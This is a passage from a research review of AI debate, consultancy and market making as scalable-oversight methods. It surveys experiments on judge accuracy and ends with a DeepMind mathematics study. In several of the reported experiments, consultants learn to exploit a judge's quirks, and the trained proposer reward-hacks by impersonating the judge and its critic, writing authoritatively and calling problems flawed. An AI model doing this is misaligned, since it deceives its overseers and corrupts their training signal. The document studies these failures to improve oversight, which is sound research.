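The debater's win rate against other versions of itself rose from 31% to 67%. The consultant convinced the judge 36% of the time at first and about 50% of the time by the end.

The judge became more accurate as the debaters improved. Its accuracy was 4 percentage points higher with the fully trained debater than with the version before DPO, which is very unlikely to be due to chance ($p < 10^{-6}$), and it improved on both easier and harder questions. Accuracy showed no clear trend as the consultants improved, in any of the three forms of consultancy. The consultants had learned to win more often without helping the judge find the answer.

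The speeches changed in ways that fit this. Fully trained debaters quoted 96% more words from the story than before DPO, while consultants quoted 70% fewer, though the consultants' figure varied so much that the drop is barely statistically significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech repeated its first, even though it had been told to include new material.

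To test whether the models had learned to persuade in general or only to persuade this judge, Arnesen and colleagues also had an untrained GPT-4o judge the same models and compared the win rates. The two judges' win rates had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. This suggests that consultants learned to exploit quirks of one judge, but the evidence is weaker than the difference in correlations makes it seem. The consultants' win rates covered a narrower range, which by itself lowers a correlation, and an untrained judge that tends to agree with any lone advocate would further blur the differences between consultants.

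The one-speech models provide a cleaner test because a debate and a double consultancy then look the same to the judge, and only the training of the speakers differs. The two sets of models began level, but in the second half of training, every version of the debater led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant. The difference was significant for all but the final consultant. Making the reward depend on a rival case therefore seems to improve the arguments, even when neither side can answer the other.

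### Selection instead of training

The hope that better debaters would produce better verdicts came partly from Khan and colleagues, who had worked with the same kind of hidden story earlier in 2024. They drew candidate arguments, sometimes 16 or more, from models such as GPT-4-Turbo and kept the one that another model, also unable to see the story, rated most persuasive. They did not train the debaters. Model judges were right 76% of the time with debate, 54% with consultancy and 48% without any help. For human judges, the figures were 88%, 78% and 60%.

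More selection for persuasiveness made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate. Much of the decline in consultancy was probably due to the judge. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael called it far too exploitable because it accepted the consultant's answer about 90% of the time. When his group later used a judge trained to be calibrated, consultancy's accuracy stayed flat. The two experiments also used different models and kinds of optimization, so the judge may not be the whole explanation.

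Khan and colleagues found that debaters won more often when they had the correct answer, and that this advantage grew as they became more persuasive. A margin needs this pattern to stay useful as models improve. But in a more recent study with human listeners, Jones and colleagues found a smaller advantage for true claims when the persuader was an AI than when it was a person, and they suggest that the advantage may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive. However, their persuaders faced no opponent and had no verified quotations, and Khan and colleagues expected their own result to depend on such quotations. Without them, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story.

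Even with an opponent and real evidence, the two sides did not always argue equally well. When human judges got a debate wrong, the most common reason was that the side with the right answer had argued weakly, usually because it chose poor quotations.

### Comparing truthful and deceptive agents

Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues object to comparing protocols by the judge's accuracy. They imagine a protocol in which an AI chooses which answer to argue for and the judge always believes it. When they let Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose its side on a sample of grade-school mathematics questions, it chose the correct one more than 90% of the time. The judge would therefore be very accurate, even though nothing in the protocol would discourage the AI from lying.

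Their agent score difference, described earlier, detects this. A judge who believes everything rewards an agent equally for arguing the true answer and the false one, so the difference is zero.

They also consider single consultancy a weak baseline, because debate always lets the judge hear both sides, while half the time a lone consultant presents only the wrong one. This objection applies to the comparison between 68% and 77% in the hidden-story experiment, but not to ensembled and double consultancy, which always include both sides. In a debate with simultaneous speeches, the judge reads the same transcript whichever debater one regards as the agent, so the agent score difference only measures the judge's own score.

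For their test, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues replaced the logarithm with a squared-error score, which avoids infinite values. On this scale, 0 means truth and falsehood score the same, and 2 means the judge always ends up certain of the truth.

| Protocol | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| The judge's unaided opinion | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions | 1.23 |
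| Consultancy with questions from the judge, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Debate improved only a little on a judge that could often solve the problems itself. But the judge did far worse when it could question a lone consultant. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues think the conversation let the consultant manipulate the judge. The prompts may also have contributed, because only consultants were told that it did not matter whether their arguments were correct.

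An average can hide questions on which the false answer earns a higher reward than the true one. If a model in training can choose its answer, training will reinforce lying on those questions. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues propose looking at the worst scores as well as the average, since a single missed harmful action could be catastrophic.

### When the judge can see the whole problem

A second advocate is unusually valuable when the judge can't read the story, because each new speech can reveal more evidence from it. Ethan Elasky, Frank Nakasako and Naman Goyal removed that advantage in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*. Their judges saw an entire programming task or visual logic puzzle and a proposed solution, and had to say whether the solution was correct.

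A critic helped in three of five pairings of a stronger arguing model with a weaker judge, raising macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points over a consultancy with no critic. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong solutions. On the programming tasks, Elasky and colleagues also tried adding a second independent consultant instead of a critic, but this did not match the critic's improvement. A second consultant supplied most of the benefit in the hidden-story result, where it had to argue for the rival answer. On the programming tasks, nobody had to oppose the proposed solution, and adding a consultant evidently isn't enough without that opposition.

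The two experiments had similar results on replies. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge's performance did not change when they removed all the later speeches and kept only the solution and the critic's opening position. Both results concern the accuracy of verdicts at test time. Replies could still matter in training, where the prospect of a reply might discourage bad arguments.

Debate has also done better than a lone advocate with human judges and no hidden text. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), people chose between two statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. Debate raised their accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy left it roughly unchanged, at 51.3% before and 48.8% after. The debate group started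 lower and so had more room to improve, but it also finished higher.

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) reports a similar advantage for debate on claims about COVID-19, both among people with mainstream views and among skeptics. When a consultant argued alone against what mainstream judges already believed, the judges' accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%. Both experiments compare debate with a single consultant, so they cannot show whether people benefited from the exchange or just from hearing the other case.

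Model judges, which would have to do most of the judging in training, gained less. Carro and colleagues found that debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but that Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop just short of statistical significance.

### What training on the margin would reward

Arnesen and colleagues used ensembled and double consultancy only to evaluate models. The consultants had trained on the one-sided score, so the 72% and 75% figures measure how well a comparison works on arguments that nobody had optimized to beat it.

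The formula for ensembled consultancy subtracts the rival answer's score, but this does not change which speeches the reward favors when each model argues for an assigned answer. Suppose two speeches for $A$ earn confidences of 0.70 and 0.60, and an independent speech for $B$ earns 0.50. The margins are 0.20 and 0.10, so the better speech still leads by 0.10, as it would if nobody had argued for $B$, because the judge of $A$'s speech never sees $B$'s. Training on this reward would therefore presumably produce the same repetitive consultants. The subtraction can make a difference only when the policy also chooses which answer to give, or when it writes both arguments and can weaken one on purpose.

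Double consultancy is different because the judge's confidence in $A$ depends on both texts. Training on debates with one speech per side is very close to training on that score, and it produced more useful arguments than one-sided training. But the debaters were small models trained only briefly, and in the writing experiment described earlier, the policy's most successful trick took hundreds of steps to emerge.

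No later published run seems to have trained a policy on the margin while letting it choose its answer. The closest is a side experiment by Kenton and colleagues, in which a judge compared two solutions to the same mathematics problem. The policy hacked this judge faster than it hacked a judge that read only one solution. However, both solutions were attempts by the same policy, not opposing cases for two assigned answers.

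Accurate verdicts also do not by themselves make models truthful. Because the experimenters assigned the sides, the debaters never had to decide which answer was right, and their training gave them no reason to prefer the true one. Michael points out in *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the experiments so far help the supervisor to be right more often, whereas the aim is to train models that are right more often. Training such models would mean using the verdicts to reward a model for its answers, and at 77% accuracy, nearly a quarter of those verdicts would favor the wrong answer.

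## Judging again until no argument changes the verdict: market making and human judges

In the hidden-story experiments, the judge gave a verdict after a fixed number of speeches, even if one more argument would have changed it. Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes continuing until no argument changes the verdict, and training a model to predict that final verdict. This label is better than the first verdict only if hearing more arguments tends to move judges toward the truth, and experiments on that have had mixed results.

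### Predicting the last verdict

The proposal involves a judge and two models. The market maker predicts how likely the judge will think a claim is after hearing all the arguments. The adversary writes the arguments. Training on one question works like this:

1. The market maker gives a prediction, $p_1$.
2. The adversary writes whatever argument it expects to move the prediction furthest, in either direction.
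3. The market maker reads the argument and gives a new prediction, $p_2$.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the predictions stop changing or the rounds run out.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final verdict, $p_*$.

At each step $t$, the adversary's reward is the size of the change it caused:

$$r_t = |p_{t+1} - p_t|.$$

The market maker's penalty depends on how far its prediction was from the final verdict. A standard choice is the log loss,

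$$-p_*\ln p_t - (1-p_*)\ln(1-p_t),$$

which is smallest when $p_t = p_*$. After training, developers discard the adversary and put their questions to the market maker alone.

Here is an invented run on a false claim, in which the judge's final verdict is 0.25:

| What the adversary argues | Prediction before | Prediction after | Adversary's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A persuasive but false case for the claim | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.30 |
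| The flaw in that case | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| A minor point in the claim's favor | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| Nothing new | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

The market maker's log losses for the predictions 0.60, 0.90, 0.20 and 0.25 are 0.81, 1.75, 0.57 and 0.56. The largest loss is for the 0.90 it predicted just after the false argument, so training teaches it to discount arguments that it expects someone to refute. Once its prediction stays near 0.25, the adversary gets no reward for the false argument.

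Market making partly addresses a weakness of the re-judgment check, which uses the lowest confidence and so can fail a true answer because of a false objection. If a false objection lowers the prediction for a true answer from 0.80 to 0.30, the adversary can earn 0.50 by explaining what was wrong with the objection and bringing the prediction back to 0.80. A critic whose only aim is to lower confidence would never do that, although some trained debates give the proposer a turn to rebut.

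The name comes from an analogy between arguments and a trader's manipulation of a prediction market. The trader can change the probability of an event after betting on it. If a share that pays \$1 when the event happens costs \$0.60, \$10 buys about 16.7 shares. Raising the probability to 0.90 makes them worth \$15 on average, a profit of \$5. The trader could instead spend the \$10 betting against the event at \$0.40 a share and lower its probability to 0.20, for an average profit of \$10. Because the trader can profit by moving the probability in either direction, a stable price suggests that no profitable manipulation remains.

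Hubinger expects this endpoint to be somewhat better than a debate's, because it accounts for every persuasive position, not only the two the debaters chose. But he concedes that a false argument might convince people more than any true one even after they have heard every counterargument, in which case the verdict would be stable but wrong.

### Whether training would get there

The scheme needs the adversary to be myopic, meaning it maximizes its reward for the current step and ignores later steps. Otherwise it might release information in small pieces to earn more in total. Katja Grace had earlier suggested paying a liar whenever the liar's information changes your mind, and Paul Christiano rejected that idea for this reason. Hubinger regards the requirement as an advantage. Many proposals need models that don't plan beyond the current episode, and he thinks it should be easier to detect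 whether a model plans ahead at all than how far ahead it plans.

In the discussion below the proposal, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that even a myopic adversary would lead to the intended endpoint. In his coin example, with numbers filled in here, 70 of 100 coins show heads, but the judge can look at only ten, one at a time. The judge estimates the total by adding half of the unseen coins to the heads seen so far, which gives 50 at the start. If the adversary reveals ten coins at random, about seven will be heads and the estimate will end near 52. The market maker can see all the coins but can't know which ones the adversary will reveal, so each reveal moves its prediction by about 0.4 on average. The adversary is therefore rewarded at every step, whereas it would get nothing if the market maker settled on the right answer immediately. The final verdict of about 52 is a slightly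 better label than the initial 50, but it is still far from the true count of 70.

Hubinger replied that such an adversary isn't myopic in the sense he intended. Revealing coins at random works only because the market maker has learned to expect randomness, so the adversary would be exploiting the effect of its own habits on the market maker's predictions. A myopic adversary, as he means it, takes the market maker as it is and picks the best argument against it. Shah then asked how anyone would train such an adversary, since ordinary training reinforces whatever gets more reward. Hubinger proposed inspecting the models' internals during training and penalizing signs of planning, but acknowledged that nobody knows whether this would work. Shah's objection seems strong to me in theory, because debate is a zero-sum game whose endpoint self-play can approach, and market making offers no such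 guarantee.

Market making can also require very long arguments. Suppose the question is the sum of 1,024 numbers and the judge can only add two numbers at a time. Debaters can settle this in about ten steps, because each step halves the disputed part of the list. In market making, the judge has no reason to trust a claim about half the list, so the adversary has to go through about a thousand additions. Hubinger suggested letting the adversary cite the market maker's own predictions for the two halves, which the judge only has to add together. Shah pointed out that such citations can be circular: "8 − 5 = 2" might rest on "2 + 5 = 8", which rests on "8 − 5 = 2". In a debate, the opponent can expose a short circle like this.

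Hubinger's main safeguard against lying is cross-examination, an idea from OpenAI's 2019 debate research that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe in *Writeup*. Each argument comes with a frozen copy of the adversary that wrote it. At the next step, the adversary can question that copy or inspect its internals, and show the judge any contradiction it finds. In the invented run, exposing the false case earned 0.70, more than twice what the false case had earned. If the adversary always catches its own lies, they stop affecting the final answer and it has no reason to tell them. Cross-examination does nothing about arguments that mislead without lying, such as those based on a sincere mistake or an unrepresentative example.

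Cross-examination also can't help if the judge stops reading arguments. Another commenter, Ofer, imagined a first argument that changes the judge's mind and persuades the judge to read nothing further. The prediction would then be stable. Some questions may also take longer to settle than any training run allows. One commenter asked what would have happened if someone in 1690 had used the method to judge whether liberal democracy was a good idea. After a fixed number of rounds, the verdict might reflect little more than that person's background and temperament. Hubinger would therefore stop only when the predictions converge, but he could not say how a market maker would handle questions that take longer to settle than those it trained on.

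### Trials without training

The published trials test the procedure without the rewards. *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (Holmes, 2024) showed that open-weight models could play both roles, but did not implement the reinforcement learning. *From Competition to Coordination* (Gho, Muppavarapu and colleagues, 2025) ran a larger test, also without training. The same model acted as market maker and adversary, and the market maker's own last prediction was the final verdict. The adversary wrote one sentence at a time and was told not to make anything up. A run ended after ten predictions, or earlier if the last three were within 0.2 of each other.

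The tests covered 16 models and five collections of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. The last verdict was more accurate than the first in 58 of the 80 combinations of model and collection. Qwen models gained most, improving by an average of 6 to 10 percentage points. The GPT and Llama families gained about 1 to 5 points on four of the collections and lost about a point on the fifth. The larger gains were mostly in mid-sized models, and gpt-oss-120b became less accurate on four collections.

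This is modest support for using the last verdict as a label. Gho and colleagues also report accuracy up to 8% higher than with debate. But they measured the gains above against the first verdict from the same run, so some of those gains may have come from giving the model more chances to think, regardless of the arguments' content. Their stopping rule is also loose, since it counts predictions of 0.45, 0.55 and 0.60 as stable even though the answer changes from no to yes. The adversary was instructed to be honest and got no reward for moving the prediction, so the test doesn't show how the procedure would hold up against an adversary trained to win.

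Model judges may also change their verdicts too easily when a rebuttal comes as a follow-up. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, gave eight models multiple-choice questions and paired each model's answer with a conflicting one from another model. Models endorsed the conflicting answer more often when a user presented it as a challenge in the next turn than when they compared the two answers side by side. Detailed reasoning made them more likely to accept the challenge even when its conclusion was wrong, and casual remarks swayed them more than formal critiques did.

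A verdict after a rebuttal can therefore differ from the first just because the rebuttal came later. The effect may be smaller in a re-judgment check, where the judge usually has no answer of its own to defend or abandon and no user to please. Still, trainers could reduce the risk by giving a fresh judge the argument and the rebuttal together, instead of asking the original judge to reconsider.

### Whether people move toward the truth

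Carro and colleagues measured this directly by asking people for a verdict before and after a debate. They used 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false statement, about ten little-known developments in science and technology. One pair concerned US policy toward supersonic aircraft in the 1970s. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, and the researchers varied whose argument came first on the page. About half the participants began with a correct general belief about the topic and half with a false one.

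The study collected 507 human judgments across five experiments, but only one experiment was a plain debate in which a single judge answered the question being debated. That experiment produced the rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% mentioned earlier (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests), which fits 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people. The slight drop under consultancy could easily have been chance (p = 1.0).

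In the debate group, the last verdict was clearly the better label, but it was still wrong 42% of the time. The evidence that debate beats consultancy is weaker than it might seem from the two p-values, because the groups finished only about nine points apart, and a difference that size could easily be due to chance in samples of this size.

Judges' confidence helped to identify the better labels. Across the debate and group-discussion experiments, 61.3% of all verdicts after the debate were correct, compared with 74.0% of those given with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Combining judges' verdicts also helped. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual verdicts and weighted each vote by the voter's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it (p = .028). Discussing the debate as a group did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before the discussion and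 62.2% after it. A trainer with several human judges would probably do better to collect their verdicts separately.

Model judges started with far higher accuracy and had less to gain:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | .028 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | .044 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 1.0 |
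| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | .068 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | below .01 |

For Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3-4B, the first verdict would have been the better label, although the decline for Claude Sonnet 4 is not statistically significant. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. The larger models' training data probably included many of these facts, so the false side's arguments could lower their accuracy more than the true side's could raise it.

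Debate could also entrench a false belief. When the researchers told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it. With a correct belief, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4%. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2% despite the false belief. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers told the models both to keep to a perspective and to abandon it if the arguments were good enough. The experiment was also limited because its questions needed specialist knowledge but little reasoning, no outside expert checked the statements, and nobody had trained the debaters to exploit the judges.

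### What the opponent protects

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half skeptical, judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges could question the GPT-4o advocates, which had access to reference sources. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

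Among judges with mainstream views, a right verdict became wrong in 22.9% of sessions with a lone consultant, compared with 8.6% of debates. Subtracting the verdicts that were right all along from the final accuracy shows that about 15% went from wrong to right in both cases. For these judges, then, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* suggests that debate's advantage came almost entirely from protecting correct verdicts.

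Skeptical judges, by contrast, improved under both protocols, from 62.0% to 69.0% with debate and from 59.3% to 64.3% with consultancy. The difference between the final figures was not statistically significant (p = 0.2).

Across all judges, consultants arguing for a wrong answer persuaded about half of those who had started with the right answer to abandon it. Consultants arguing for the right answer corrected about three quarters of those who had started out wrong. Consultants were therefore somewhat more persuasive when arguing for the right answer, even without an opponent, but half is a high failure rate for a verdict that is supposed to improve on the judge's first opinion.

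### When further research confirms a wrong answer

A judge could also reconsider alone, by looking for evidence instead of listening to a critic. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues tested this in *Confirmation Bias* (2026) and found little benefit. They first reexamined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model alone. Bowman's team thought cross-examining the model had helped, but on the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent fewer messages than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5, compared with 5.6), and accuracy was highest when people sent none.

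Recchia and colleagues suspect that people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. The message counts don't prove this, because harder questions also tend to produce longer conversations. But deference would explain how people and models could do well together without anyone catching the model's mistakes. The pattern did not appear in a second set of questions, about long stories that people had no time to read.

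In their first experiment, 192 people had access to GPT-3.5 while answering questions that were hard to answer unaided. The model alone was right 75% of the time. People who could talk to it were right 69% of the time, significantly less often (p = 0.003). People who also saw a short argument for each answer were right 73% of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score (p = 0.37), so they did no better than if they had accepted its answers.

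In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. They gave one estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, another after seeing it, and a final one after about 20 minutes of online research. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and participants knew only that it was usually right. Half the participants also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

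The research questions did not improve final accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without (p = 0.19). In both groups, research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Many participants took their failure to find contradicting evidence as support for the answer. Such evidence was hard to find, and experts judged that only 39% of the suggested questions for the wrong answers were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the truth. A good critic would find that evidence for them, so the experiment is a better test of reconsidering alone than of reconsidering after a rebuttal.

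Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues' objection to accuracy applies here too. A judge who accepted everything GPT-4 wrote would be right 75% of the time but would reward right and wrong answers equally. People's final estimates were somewhat more useful than that, because they moved toward GPT-4's answer less when it was wrong than when it was right. But the reward for wrong answers would still have gone up after the research, when a check should bring it down.

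The same point affects how to read the comparisons between debate and consultancy. In both studies of human judges described above, the consultant argued for the wrong answer half the time. Recchia and colleagues argue that researchers should also compare debate with a consultant that picks its own answer and is usually right, since it is hard to be more accurate than a judge who just trusts such a model.

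### Letting the critic overrule the judge

Hearing more arguments may not correct a judge's systematic errors, because a trained debater can keep steering toward the questions the judge gets wrong. In a 2025 post for the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Geoffrey Irving proposes a form of debate that allows for such errors. One debater, Alice, tries to show that a statement is true, and the other, Bob, tries to show that it is not. During the debate, a human judge answers smaller questions. Irving assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction $\varepsilon$ of questions, but not that anyone knows which ones.

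Bob may choose a set of questions on which to replace the judge's answer with whatever he likes, as long as the set contains no more than that fraction. In symbols, $R(x) = 1$ marks the questions he overrules, $\mu$ is the distribution from which questions come, and the limit is

$$\Pr_{x \sim \mu}[R(x) = 1] \le \varepsilon.$$

If both players have unlimited ability, Alice wins exactly when she has an argument that holds up despite any errors within the allowance. The verdict is then a more cautious label than an ordinary verdict after rebuttal, because Bob can both answer Alice and remove the judgments she relies on most.

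Suppose there are 10,000 equally likely questions and $\varepsilon$ is 1%, so Bob may overrule 100 answers. He can defeat an argument that depends on a single human answer by overruling that answer, but he can't defeat one with 150 separate supports, any one of which would be enough. Few real arguments have that much redundancy. A commenter on the post raised this worry using the question of whether a particular program ever stops running. Only a tiny fraction of all possible questions bear on that program, so Bob could overrule every relevant answer and stay within his limit, and many true statements would then lose.

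The allowance also depends on which questions the error rate is measured over. A judge might be wrong on only 1% of the questions people normally ask, but trained debaters could steer the debate into that 1%, and the judge might then be wrong on nearly every question they raise. Irving notes that developers can always observe which questions the debaters ask, but may not know the distribution of normal ones. For either set of questions, the claim that the judge's error rate stays below $\varepsilon$ remains an assumption.

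A complete list of the questions Bob would overrule is also far too large to write down. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start, named Cliff, and asking Cliff about each question as it comes up. Cliff returns to the same saved state every time, so earlier questions can't influence his answers. Developers can test him on sample questions to make sure he doesn't overrule too many. But Cliff must work out in advance which errors will matter, and Irving does not yet know how to let him do this gradually.

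When asked how to choose $\varepsilon$ without knowing the right answers, Irving gave two options. Developers could have larger teams of experts spend longer on a sample of questions and see how often the judge's answers change. Or they could raise $\varepsilon$ until the system stops making progress on useful work, then lower it a little. The second option needs no ground truth, but it bases $\varepsilon$ on how much caution developers can accept, so $\varepsilon$ may be much lower than the judge's actual error rate.

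## Training a critic against the proposer: Google DeepMind's mathematics experiment

In the hidden-story experiment, the researchers assigned each model an answer to argue for, so training could make it a better advocate but could not make it right more often. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported an experiment in which the model chose its own answers to mathematics problems. It earned a reward when a judge accepted them, while a critic tried to change the judge's mind. The model learned to fool the judge when it was trained without the critic. Accuracy peaked slightly higher with the critic and stayed there, but only after the researchers limited how much the critic could write.

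### The game and its reward

The problems came from a private collection similar to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. Each problem has a reference answer, so a program can check whether a solution's final answer is correct. Kenton and colleagues set aside half the problems for validation. Except in one comparison run, they used the reference answers only to measure the effects of training.

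The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the frozen judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The judge solved 66.7% of the validation problems when working alone. The policy started slightly below that accuracy and soon exceeded it. This setup simulates a developer using one generation of models to supervise the training of the next, which Kenton and colleagues consider a natural way for AI development to proceed.

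In the baseline, the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is correct. In the two-turn debate, a critic reads the solution and writes a short critique, and the judge reads both. A three-turn version lets the proposer reply to the critique. Kenton and colleagues also trained the policy directly on the reference answers, with no judge, to estimate an upper limit on performance.

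If $r$ is the share of the judge's eight separate verdicts that accept the answer, the rewards are

$$R_{\text{proposer}} = r, \qquad R_{\text{critic}} = 1 - r.$$

Averaging the eight verdicts makes the reward less noisy, but they all come from one model and share its systematic errors. Using several judge models may not help much. Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges, including some that mixed different models, and none of their methods for combining the verdicts significantly improved accuracy.

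One policy plays both roles under different prompts, so the two sides have the same underlying skill. Neither side can gain votes unless the other loses them. Each player reasons in private before writing the text that the other player and the judge will see. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random, generates a single version of the turns before it, then generates several versions of the chosen turn. It plays each version through to a verdict and updates the policy on the chosen turn only. In a two-turn debate, about half of each batch therefore trains solutions and the rest trains critiques.

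After training, only the proposer's first answer matters. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defense attorney who argues as strongly as possible regardless of the facts, and accept that the critic may lie. On this view, a false objection does harm only when the judge believes it and the proposer loses reward for a correct answer.

### Measuring how well the verdicts track the truth

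To detect hacking, Kenton and colleagues compared the judge's verdicts with the reference answers. Suppose the judge accepts $a$ right answers and rejects $b$ right ones, and accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$ wrong ones. The Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, combines the four counts:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two yes-or-no variables. It is 1 when every verdict is correct, 0 when the verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and −1 when every verdict is wrong. *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score* (Chicco and Jurman, 2020) recommends it because it is high only when a classifier does well on all four counts (true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives). Accuracy can be high just because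 one kind of case is common.

Here are four invented judges, each of which sees 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones:

| Judge | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Average reward for the proposer | Judge's accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fairly reliable | 630 | 60 | 0.69 | 87% | 0.69 |
| Fooled by the proposer | 693 | 240 | 0.93 | 75% | 0.35 |
| Fooled by the critic | 210 | 15 | 0.23 | 50% | 0.27 |
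| Accepts 95% of everything | 665 | 285 | 0.95 | 68% | 0 |

The reward rises when the proposer fools the judge and falls when the critic fools it, but the MCC falls in both cases. The last judge is right 68% of the time, but its verdicts convey no information.

Kenton and colleagues define reward hacking as a fall in the judge's MCC during training. The MCC can also fall without reward hacking, because it depends on the share of answers that are right. If the first judge made errors at the same rates on 950 right answers and 50 wrong ones, its MCC would be 0.45. The effect is small over the range of accuracies in this experiment. Going from 66% right answers to 75% would lower that judge's MCC only from 0.70 to 0.68. The MCC can also fall because a better policy may make mistakes that are harder to catch, even if it has learned nothing about persuasion.

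For these reasons, the MCC is best read together with accuracy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) includes accuracy, or more generally the true reward, in its definition of hacking. It starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward on the starting policy's behavior, and counts optimization as hacking only if the optimized policy earns less true reward than the starting one. By that stricter standard, a policy could fool its judge increasingly often without hacking, as long as it remained more accurate than at the start. A positive correlation does not guarantee safety either. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) describes agents that pursued a proxy at the expense of the true reward even though the correlation between the two, while lower than for earlier versions of the agents, was still high.

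### A small gain in the peak, and a peak that lasts

Without a critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell steadily, and accuracy peaked and then declined. With a critic, the reward rose less, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy leveled off near its peak.

| What set the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, no critic | 72.6% |
| Judge, after reading a critique | 74.7% |
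| Reference answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the peak by 2.1 percentage points, and training on the reference answers raised it by 4.7. The critic therefore recovered

$$\frac{74.7 - 72.6}{77.3 - 72.6} \approx 0.45,$$

or 45% of the gap. This share is less certain than it looks. The figure without a critic pools three runs, and the figure with one pools four runs that differed in word limit or prompt, but the ceiling comes from a single run. If that run's true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval, 75.9%, the share would be about 66%. Kenton and colleagues also estimate a 99.87% probability that the peak with a critic is really the higher of the two, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence.

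The researchers consider the lasting accuracy more important than the higher peak. Finding the peak requires reference answers, because someone has to measure accuracy throughout training and keep the best version. On tasks without known answers, a trainer would see only the reward, which in the baseline kept rising after accuracy had begun to fall. The trainer would therefore need luck to stop at the baseline's peak of 72.6%. With a critic, accuracy levelled off close to its peak of 74.7%, so stopping at almost any late point would have given nearly that score.

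Some of the lasting accuracy may come from slower training rather than from the critic. To keep the two-player training stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter and used only half of each batch to train solutions. These changes should delay hacking even without a critic, and the researchers report no baseline slowed to match.

The debate runs do appear to have had time to settle, though. Kenton and colleagues matched proposers from one point in training against critics from slightly earlier and later points, because the win rate can stay stable while both players improve. Proposers kept improving until about 40% of the way through training, and critics until about 25%. After that, neither improved consistently, and there were no clear cycles in which each side kept relearning old strategies. Accuracy leveled off at about the same point and held up for the rest of training.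 A baseline with the lower learning rate would still have been the better test.

### What the proposer learned without a critic

According to the prompt, a judge would evaluate the model's solution and an opponent named Bob would look for errors. The most common hack was to impersonate one of them. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the baseline's solutions included commentary in the voice of the judge or Bob, and by 60% nearly all did.

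One published example concerns a secretary who always types the letter on top of a pile. Nine letters arrive in order during the day, letter 8 has been typed by lunchtime, and the task is to count the possible typing orders for the afternoon. The model noticed that any of the first seven letters might be left on the pile, assumed that letter 9 always comes next, and answered $2^7 = 128$. But letter 9 may already have been typed, or it may arrive after some of the others are done. If $k$ of the first seven letters remain, there are $k+2$ possibilities, and the correct count is

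$$\sum_{k=0}^{7}\binom{7}{k}(k+2) = 704.$$

After its solution, the model added several paragraphs in which Bob finds no flaws and the judge finds the logic sound, and ended with fragments about being rewarded. The real judge repeated the faulty argument with approval and accepted the answer.

The model also learned to write in an authoritative tone, take unjustified shortcuts and declare problems flawed. As training went on, the judge's evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

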